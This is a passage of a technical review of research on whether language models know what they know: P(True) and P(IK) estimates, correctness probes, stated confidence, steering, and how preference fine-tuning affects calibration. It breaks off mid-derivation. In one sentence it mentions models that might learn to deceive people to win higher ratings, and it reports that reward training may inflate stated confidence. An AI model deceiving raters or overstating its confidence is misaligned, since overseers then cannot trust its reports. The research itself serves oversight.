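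Another method skips the judging and measures only how much the samples vary, on the theory that consistent answers are more likely to be correct. The researchers tried this with 200 samples per question. It gave a useful signal on trivia, but on programming tasks it became less informative as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs.

On almost every task, answers that the model gave a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers in general, and this difference grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that as models grow, they improve faster at checking answers than at giving them. That would help oversight, but the evidence comes from four sizes of one company's base models. Their best results also came from prompts that included graded examples, which an ordinary user would not have.

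### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the researchers trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly.

They began by sampling 30 answers to each trivia question and grading them. The share that was correct became the target. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training set contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a new output to the network, called a value head, which produces a single probability at the end of the question, and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. For a question with k right answers out of 30, the training loss is

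$$-\bigl[k \log p + (30-k)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

and it is smallest when p = k/30. The training therefore rewards a calibrated estimate, as a proper scoring rule does. The researchers also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gain in early tests and dropped it.

The target measures how often the model succeeds, which is slightly different from what it knows. In an example from Owain Evans, given in a footnote, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks numbers at random.

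On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. It also responded sensibly to information it had never seen in training. For example, P(IK) was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, but rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Hints for mathematics problems also raised P(IK), and good hints raised it more, though misleading hints partly fooled the model.

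Results varied much more on other kinds of task. The researchers compared a 52-billion-parameter model trained for P(IK) on trivia alone with one also trained on arithmetic, LAMBADA and writing Python functions. Neither model was trained on GSM8K.

| Tested on | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
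| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows discrimination carrying over without calibration. A model trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems better than it ranked trivia questions, yet its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the model trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, neither discrimination nor calibration carried over. The model gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always reporting 50%.

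On new tasks, the model trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, which wastes a reviewer's time but is fairly safe. Training on more tasks did not reliably keep the model's errors in this safer direction. On GSM8K, the additional training improved calibration overall but made the model overconfident instead of underconfident. Without graded answers from a new task, a developer can't tell in advance whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident on it.

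### Learning from graded answers

The Anthropic models were not public, and later work on open models found less encouraging results from prompting alone. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tested versions of LLaMA and Mistral on MMLU questions with the options removed, so the models had to write their own answers. The models' confidence was poorly calibrated, whether they were asked if their answer was true or asked for a percentage. More accurate models were no better calibrated and only slightly better at discrimination.

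This result is consistent with the 2022 results, despite appearing to contradict them, because the prompts in this comparison contained no graded examples, and Kadavath's group had also found P(True) poorly calibrated without examples from the task. In both studies, the model needed graded answers to be well calibrated, and Kapoor's group supplied them in training.

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* compared three ways of training a model to judge its own answers, using about 20,000 graded answers from 16 existing datasets. The method that needed the least compute trained a *probe*, a small network that reads the language model's internal state, and left the model itself unchanged. The other two also adjusted the language model through a small set of added parameters, and the best of the three included the question "is the answer correct?" in the prompt.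 Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat methods that used no training, and it worked nearly as well as training on all 20,000. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 29.9% to 10.8%.

On free-form answers, a score like this is only as reliable as the grading. Kapoor's group used GPT-3.5 to grade answers because it saved money. In a check on five subjects, GPT-3.5's estimates of a model's accuracy differed from human graders' estimates by 8.7 percentage points on average, which is not much less than the remaining calibration error.

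The trained confidence held up under several kinds of distribution shift. It worked about as well on social science questions, which were almost absent from the training data, as on other subjects. It carried over between multiple-choice and free-form questions, and it was lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones. Programming was a harder test. The training data contained no programming, and the researchers tried the method on 62 easy coding problems:

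| Model | Problems solved | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 70.2% | 21.4% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 41.0% | 46.4% | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Discrimination improved for all three models, while calibration improved for only one. The LLaMA row is weak evidence, because 3.2% of 62 problems is only two problems. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, saw a similar split with a much larger test set. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on graded MMLU answers and tested it on trivia questions. Its AUROC was 0.896, as good as that of a model trained on trivia, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained model. Recalibrating it on 5% of the trivia data lowered its ECE to 0.031.

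When a model moves to a new task, its confidence scores often still rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct, but the stated percentages are often wrong. The percentages are easy to correct if someone can grade a few hundred answers from the new setting. The safety argument of 2016, however, was mostly about settings that nobody had prepared for, where there would be no graded answers.

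Kapoor's group also showed the confidence scores to people, which they said earlier work had not done. They recruited 181 participants online, about 20 for each version of the study, and gave each of them 60 multiple-choice questions. Some worked without a model's help, while the others saw an answer from Mistral 7B Instruct or GPT-3.5, in some versions with a confidence score next to it. People who saw the trained scores sided with the model more often when its confidence was high and less often when it was low. People who saw random numbers did not adjust in this way.

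The effect on results was weaker. Average accuracy was about the same whichever kind of score people saw, and the participants who did worst benefited most. Participants also learned after each question whether they had been right, so they could work out how reliable the model was without any score. One wrote that they automatically agreed with the model when its score was above 45%, which can make sense for someone who doesn't know the answer to a four-option question, since a random guess would be right only 25% of the time. The study gives some evidence that people notice calibrated confidence and act on it, but it is too small, and its questions too much like an exam, to show that people make fewer serious mistakes as a result.

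### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

A model could predict its own success without any access to what it knows. Obscure questions are hard for every model, so one that has learned to recognise them will look self-aware. Kadavath and colleagues raised this problem themselves and tried to distinguish self-knowledge from the ability to recognise hard questions.

The researchers took two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture but different training text. Model A was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and Model B on one pass through the same dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. After training each model to predict its own success on trivia, the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, a model's average P(IK) should be about the same on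 the questions only it got right as on those only the other model got right.

| Set of questions | Model A's mean P(IK) | Model B's mean P(IK) |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that A alone answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that B alone answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident on the questions it could answer itself, but only by about 6 percentage points. Even on those questions, its average confidence stayed below 50%.

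This difference does not have to come from introspection. Each model had trained on its own record, so it could have learned that it tends to do well on, say, sport and badly on opera. A further experiment controlled for this by training both models on the same record. The choice of starting model made almost no difference when predicting A's success (AUROC of 0.8633 from A and 0.8631 from B), but starting from B was better for predicting B's success (0.8717 compared with 0.8460). On average, a model had an advantage of about 0.013 in predicting its own success. The authors called the results "mixed but encouraging", which seems a little generous for one pair of models.

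Later studies mostly found that other models judge a model's answers about as well as the model itself does. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B was better at judging LLaMA-2 7B's answers than LLaMA-2 7B was. They also retrained their estimator after replacing each answer in the training data with a wrong one but keeping the original grade, so that only the question could help predict the grade. The retrained estimator did clearly worse than the normally trained one but still about as well as a probe. Much of the estimator's skill therefore came from the question, and some came from checking the answer.

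The question alone can partly predict whether a model will answer it correctly. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) gave questions to a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, far too small to store many facts, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier had no access to Llama, but its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. Some of the clues were crude. Yes-or-no questions are easy to get right by guessing, and Llama did much better in some subject areas than in others.

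Seo and colleagues then removed some of these shortcuts by splitting the ParaRel dataset so that no subject area in the test appeared in training. The small encoder's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58. The AUROC of a probe of Llama's internal state also fell, from 0.89 to 0.70, but its lead over the encoder doubled. Something in the internal state seems to help beyond the type of question, though an 8-billion-parameter model also represents the meaning of questions better than a tiny encoder does. Seo and colleagues also object to testing self-knowledge with unanswerable questions, as Kapoor's group did, because the right response is the same for every model, regardless of its knowledge.

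Another model of similar ability is a fairer outside judge. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU questions. When they could see the answers, Qwen was the better judge of both models, apparently because it knew more of the correct answers. When they saw only the questions, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. This second comparison is weak evidence because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have scored about the same.

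Their other results are more convincing. An estimator trained on the records of eight other models also worked on Phi-3-mini, with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for an estimator trained specifically on Phi-3-mini's record. Evidently, many of the same questions are difficult for different language models.

That overlap could also hide real self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) points out that if two models succeed on the same questions, a probe of one model's internal state will predict the other's success well, even if each model has private information about itself. The three models tested, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. On the full test sets, probes of a model's own internal state had no consistent advantage over probes of another model's.

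The researchers then looked only at questions where the models differed, as Kadavath's group had done. On factual questions, each model's own internal state was now the better predictor for every model and dataset, but the advantage was small. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC on the two datasets with the clearest results. On mathematics, the model's own internal state had no advantage.

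This pattern makes sense because whether a model has stored a particular fact depends partly on chance details of its training, which another model has no access to, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies mostly in the problem. It also fits the small advantage found in 2022, which came from trivia. The evidence so far suggests that these models have a little self-knowledge about facts, but that most of what looks like self-knowledge is an ability to recognize difficult questions.

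Research on whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than their correctness, is more divided. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a strict standard under which a model counts as introspecting only if it describes its own state better than another model could from the same outside information. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two 8-billion-parameter models were trained to predict their own behaviour, and each did so no better than the other model did when trained on the same data. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

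Where a warning comes from may not matter to someone who only wants to know which answers to check. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* notes that giving lower confidence to difficult-looking questions can make a system more reliable without any self-knowledge. If a separate model predicts the first model's errors just as well, people can use it instead of relying on the first model's report about itself. But judgments of difficulty are learned from past questions. The small encoder in Seo's study was almost useless on new subject areas, and it would not flag an easy-looking question that one particular model happens to get wrong.

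### Correct, or only accepted as correct

The probe experiments assume that a probe trained on right and wrong answers detects correctness, but it might instead detect whether the model accepts the answer. The two usually coincide, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases in which a model confidently rejected a right answer or confidently accepted a wrong one. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics and film questions several times, then judged one right and one wrong answer to the same question. In one example, a model answered that 14 × 14 is 197 and gave its answer an 86% chance of being correct.

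Lu trained simple probes on one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested them on the other. A probe that tracked correctness would score the rejected right answers above the accepted wrong ones. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probes tended to do the reverse, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87 for scoring the accepted wrong answers higher. When Lu separated the signals for acceptance and correctness, only the acceptance signal carried over to the new subject, and it did so in all eight combinations.

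Lu chose these conflicts deliberately, so the results don't show how common such conflicts are. More complex probes might also do better. But the conflicts involve errors a system makes with high confidence, which worried Amodei's group. A probe that mostly reflects the model's own judgment will tend to miss these errors.

Kadavath and colleagues had acknowledged a related gap in their 2022 study, which did not distinguish "the truth" from "what humans say", although base models learn to imitate human writing. The distinction hardly matters for trivia, since the answer key also comes from people. It would matter for a system that had learned something people do not know or had got wrong, and they considered such cases among the most interesting for honesty.

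They listed three other limits. Models fine-tuned for a particular purpose, for example with RLHF, would be less well calibrated, and some of the methods might not work as well on them. The evidence on new domains came from only five kinds of task. The study also did not consider models that learn to deceive, for instance to win higher ratings from people, and they expected such deception to counteract the trends they had found.

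## Confidence stated in words

Most of the studies so far measured a model's confidence from its token probabilities, repeated samples or internal state. People who use a chatbot see only text, so the obvious way for them to gauge its confidence in an answer is to ask. Researchers call the number or phrase a model writes in reply *verbalized confidence*.

Researchers often had to rely on stated confidence because commercial models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 returned text but no token probabilities, as Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) noted in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* They also argued that token probabilities measure how predictable the words are, not whether the claim is true. Each word in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows" follows naturally from the words before it, so the sentence can get a high probability even though it is false. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language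 Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem, with models that write out their reasoning. Once the reasoning has ended with "the answer should be C", the letter C is very likely to come next, however weak the reasoning was.

Unlike a classifier's confidence, a language model's written "90%" is a separate output from the probabilities that produced its answer. It can therefore misstate the model's internal confidence as well as the chance that the answer is correct. For example, a model might write 90% when its internal state supports an estimate of 60%. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) takes the sceptical view that models have learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often those people are right.

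### Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

The first detailed test was *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths there differ from people's, so copying human expressions of doubt would not make it calibrated. The 21 kinds of task included addition, rounding and naming a prime number below some limit. Most had easier and harder versions, which differed in the number of digits and how the numbers were written.

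To make the training labels, the researchers had GPT-3 answer 100 questions from each version of a task and used the share it got right as the confidence for all 100 answers. In one example, GPT-3 correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, but the confidence is 19% because it usually failed at rounding such large numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 of these examples, all involving addition, subtraction or similar tasks.

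They tested the result on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training tasks and 65% on the questions with several right answers, so a calibrated model had to become more confident on those questions. The calibration error in the table is like ECE, but each bin has the same number of answers.

| Source of confidence | Brier score, several right answers | Calibration error, several right answers | Brier score, multiply and divide | Calibration error, multiply and divide |
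|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

The written numbers were clearly the best on questions with several right answers, though they were still too low. On multiplication and division they had the worst calibration error of the four, and their Brier score was no better than a constant's. Lin and colleagues called the model moderately calibrated under distribution shift, which seems generous for multiplication and division, though fair for the questions with several right answers.

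It is unclear what GPT-3 had learned. It seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in its training examples. When the researchers replaced the numbers with five words, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest", so the ordinary meaning of confidence words evidently didn't help much. But 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning, which the researchers took as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already represented something related to its chance of success.

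The labels also limited what GPT-3 could learn. Every answer to the same type of question had the same label, so the training never rewarded the model for telling right answers from wrong ones within that type.

### Asking without training

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, simply asked chat models for their best guess and the probability that it was correct. They tested five models that had gone through preference fine-tuning, which earlier work suggested could damage the calibration of token probabilities. Most of these models hid their token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling ten answers and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. The results for GPT-4 show the general pattern:

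| GPT-4's ECE | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (science) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Written probability, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Written probability, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, helped most on the two harder datasets. Psychologists had found that considering alternatives also reduces overconfidence in people. Phrases such as "almost certain" worked about as well as numbers. The researchers converted these phrases to probabilities using a survey of 123 people.

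The advantage was less consistent for other models. When asked for one guess, Claude 1 gave written probabilities that were worse calibrated on SciQ than confidence estimated from its samples. On trivia, written confidence from Claude 1 and Llama 2 was also worse than sampling at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Calibration also depended on the prompt. GPT-3.5's ECE on trivia was 0.068 when it gave the answer and the probability together, and 0.131 when it gave the probability in a second reply.

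Xiong and colleagues got worse results on harder questions, including mathematics, law and ethics. When they asked models for an answer and a confidence, average ECE ranged from 52% for GPT-3 to 18% for GPT-4, and average AUROC from 0.51 to 0.63. Most of the stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating how people talk about confidence.

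In one test, GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems and got 93.6% of them right. It gave 100% confidence to every answer, so its ECE was only 6.4%, but its stated confidence could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among several sampled answers was much more informative. For GPT-3.5 on the same problems, replacing stated confidence with agreement among five answers raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.93.

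These findings are compatible. Tian's group made a comparative claim, mostly about recalling facts, and even in their study GPT-4's written confidence was badly calibrated on questions that invited misconceptions. Xiong's group tested whether written confidence was good enough to rely on, mostly for reasoning and specialist knowledge, and found it was not. Their prompts also reduced ECE more easily than they improved discrimination. Lin's experiment had shown that training could make a model's stated confidence somewhat meaningful, but as far as anyone outside the companies knew, these chat models had not been trained that way.

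### Newer models and harder questions

Those models are now old. In May 2026, Michael and colleagues published a study of 11 models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They had preregistered it, committing to their main analyses in advance. On average, the models reported 88% confidence in their chosen answers, but 79% of the answers were right.

That average combines large errors in both directions. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, GPT-o3 was right 98% of the time with an average confidence of 76%. On logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. Psychologists documented this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

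Reading questions and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval that varies difficulty alone. The test gives a model a person's sex and current age, and the model predicts the age at which the person will die. The model also gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables provide the actual probability for any prediction, so no one has to wait to find out whether it was right. The models' average confidence was 34% for the one-year range, where the actual probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where the actual probability was 92%.

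The five models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval compared with 0.150. Some of them may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the check found almost none in Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model with an ECE of 0.040.

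The results should be read with some caution because of how the data were cleaned. The researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", although those are exactly the replies that would matter for a safety system.

The hard-easy effect is a problem for using stated confidence as a safeguard, because a threshold chosen on routine cases would let through too many wrong answers on harder ones.

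ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models in *ConfidenceBench*, published in July. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could train on them. Some needed precise calculation or careful thought about moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that a model had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

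Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is a weak human baseline. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among the four options and always reporting 25% confidence.

A Brier score worse than a random guesser's is a misleading sign of poor calibration, because the score also depends on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 was right 67% of the time and scored 0.191, which is better than the 0.22 it would have scored by always reporting 67% confidence, so its confidence carried some information. Of the five models, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have by always reporting its own accuracy (0.367 compared with 0.247).

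Together, the two studies suggest that the best models have improved a great deal since 2023, but some recent ones remain badly overconfident. Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst score of all.

### Why the numbers stay high

Rewarding models for stating accurate confidence works less well than one might expect, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (September 2026) explain why in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled ten answers to each of a large set of mathematics questions from three small open models. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and their stated confidence clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

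The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is the squared error from the Brier score, so the reward should favour honest probabilities. ECE did fall during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model mostly moved between a few high numbers until their average was about right.

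The reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward what a model actually writes. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes a particular confidence value, $u_i$ the expected reward for writing it, and J the average expected reward over all values. The training signal for that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If the model writes "30%" in only one of a thousand answers, the training signal in favour of "30%" is at most a thousandth of the difference in reward, even when 30% is correct. After training, the model still had trouble telling hard tests from easy ones. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

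Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, to get the model to use the whole scale. They sampled 50 answers to each question and scored each answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The target confidence for an answer was the average of its score and the question's success rate. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The average target is still 60%, the question's success rate, but the model also learns to separate right answers from wrong ones, which Lin's labels had not allowed. They then balanced the training data so that low targets appeared as often as high ones. On 16 benchmarks, this stage improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, and accuracy stayed about the same.

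A failed experiment on a smaller model also shows why low-confidence examples matter. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which had reported near-maximum confidence in 98% of its answers. Following the preregistered plan, Cacioli kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. Almost all the remaining labels were high-confidence, and the model's AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

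In an exploratory second attempt, Cacioli put the other questions back, and AUROC rose to 0.77. The model now almost always wrote either 95% or 5%. It was right 77% of the time when it wrote 95%, and 22% of the time when it wrote 5%. Its accuracy on trivia also fell, from 57% to 50%. The numbers had become useful for choosing which answers to check, but they were not accurate as probabilities.

Training on human preferences may also push stated confidence up if reward models favour assured answers.

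### Having a confidence and reporting one

When a model's written confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are right, the model may have no internal information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, or it may have that information and fail to express it. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 3 4B's written confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, while probes of its internal state reached between 0.62 and 0.84. At least in that model, the internal state held more information about correctness than the written confidence conveyed.

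In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Miao and Ungar studied how this happens in three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had the models solve problems without mentioning confidence, and measured how often each model succeeded over 50 attempts at the same question. They trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the values in the internal state, to predict that success rate. In separate runs, they had the models rate their chance of solving a problem, but not solve it, and trained a second probe to predict the rating the models wrote.

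The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of possible internal states. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success direction and the stated-confidence direction had a similarity below 0.04 at every layer, which is about what two random directions would have in such a large space.

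Comparing a single pair of directions might miss a more complicated connection, so the researchers also found the ten directions that best predicted each quantity. The two sets of directions were again almost as far apart as random sets. Removing the ten stated-confidence directions left the success probe with 72% to 96% of its predictive power, depending on the layer.

Other ways of finding the directions gave different results. When Miao and Ungar subtracted the average internal state in low cases from the average in high cases, the similarity reached 0.26 in the runs where the model only rated itself and fell as low as −0.63 when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They attribute this reversal to interference from reasoning, but the prompt they print asks for the rating first, so the model gave its rating before writing any reasoning.

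Researchers tested whether a direction in a model's internal state controlled its stated confidence. They used 11 versions of the rating prompt, some of which told the model to be extremely unsure of itself. For each question, they subtracted the average internal state when the model wrote less than 25% from the average when it wrote more than 75%. Adding a multiple of this difference to the internal state as the model wrote, a technique called steering, raised or lowered the stated confidence. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 86% with strong positive steering and 18% with strong negative steering. Directions found on mathematics also worked on trivia and general knowledge, and directions from base models worked on their instruction-tuned versions.

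Finally, the researchers used the success probe to choose how strongly to steer on each question. This reduced ECE on mathematics from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral 7B and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. In effect, steering made the model state the probe's estimate, much as an outside calibrator had controlled BlenderBot's hedging in 2020. A developer with such a probe could instead show its estimate directly to the user.

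Miao and Ungar conclude that bad stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". Their experiments show that the internal state contains information that predicts success, and that the written number mostly does not follow it. They do not establish that the model knows its chance of success. A blood sample can contain evidence of a disease that the patient knows nothing about, and here it took a probe trained on graded attempts to extract the information. The probe also read the internal state before the model had begun to answer, so it may largely have picked up how difficult the question was. The steering experiment shows that a direction controls the number, but not that it represents a belief.

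Interventions like these can also improve calibration while worsening discrimination. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Steering those components reduced one model's ECE on factual questions from 0.570 to 0.063, with a Brier score of 0.146. Slightly stronger steering reduced ECE to 0.020 but raised the Brier score to 0.161. The answers had not changed, so the better-calibrated confidence ratings must have been worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

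The best evidence that a model's stated confidence reflects its internal state comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind researchers tested whether Gemma 3 27B works out its confidence only when asked or already has it by the time it finishes answering. A language model processes text in order, so its internal state at the line break after an answer cannot depend on a request that comes later. When the researchers replaced that state with one from a low-confidence answer, the model reported lower confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. The state at the line break also accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain.

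This counts against the view that a written number only imitates how people talk, at least for Gemma and the two other models the group tested. It does not contradict Miao and Ungar, because an assessment that a model forms while answering can still be a poor guide to accuracy. Gemma also rated an answer it had already given, whereas the smaller models in Miao and Ungar's study rated a problem they had not yet tried. Gemma's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so it was informative but would still have missed many errors.

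## What fine-tuning on human preferences does to calibration

The safety argument made for classifiers assumed that no later training would change a model's confidence, but chatbots are fine-tuned on human preferences after pretraining. A model can please people without having accurate probabilities, so there is no particular reason to expect the base model's calibration to survive. Most studies have found that fine-tuning makes calibration worse, but they disagree about which stage is responsible.

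### Before and after fine-tuning

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested an RLHF model that Anthropic had trained from the same base models to be a helpful and harmless assistant. Its probabilities were badly calibrated on three sets of questions. The researchers were not surprised, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Temperature scaling with a single value, T = 2.5, largely fixed the calibration on all three.

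Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found something similar in a test of gender bias, where RLHF models scored about the same as a plain language model run at a lower temperature. RLHF seemed to have made the probabilities more extreme without changing much else. But Kadavath's group warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature could not undo.

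The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which show GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice exam questions before and after fine-tuning. The base model's confidence was close to its accuracy, but the fine-tuned model was much less well calibrated.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured calibration separately at each training stage, using the open base model LLaMA-7B. They took the probability of the predicted token as the model's confidence. The tests were predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of names in Wikipedia articles, and answering MMLU questions.

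Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and in almost every run calibration kept worsening as training went on. Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and responses that a GPT model had generated from 175 seed tasks, did the most harm. Conversations written by volunteers did less. Zhu's group suggested that variety in the training data helps preserve calibration, and showed that Alpaca's responses were more alike in meaning than the volunteers'. That explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

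The researchers then applied RLHF to a model tuned on Alpaca and found no significant further increase in ECE. This is limited evidence that RLHF does not harm calibration, because the reward model had learned from rankings by GPT-4 instead of people. The researchers also used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. In the same study, calibration barely deteriorated during instruction tuning with LoRA either, so the result may have more to do with LoRA than with RLHF.

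These findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI compared the model before any fine-tuning with the model after RLHF, so its plots don't show how much of the change came from RLHF and how much from any earlier fine-tuning. Zhu's group began its RLHF comparison after instruction tuning, when calibration had already worsened. A company's RLHF is also probably much more intensive than a short run with LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model.

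Calibration also differs widely between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

All four studies measured token probabilities, and written confidence can behave differently, as Tian's group found with GPT-4.

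### How a reward sharpens probabilities

A short derivation shows why one temperature could repair Anthropic's model. RLHF usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before RLHF. For one question with possible answers y, the quantity to maximize is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

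Here $\pi(y)$ is the new model's probability for an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability, $r(y)$ is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot bring any gain. This means that $r(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ must be the same for every answer, which gives

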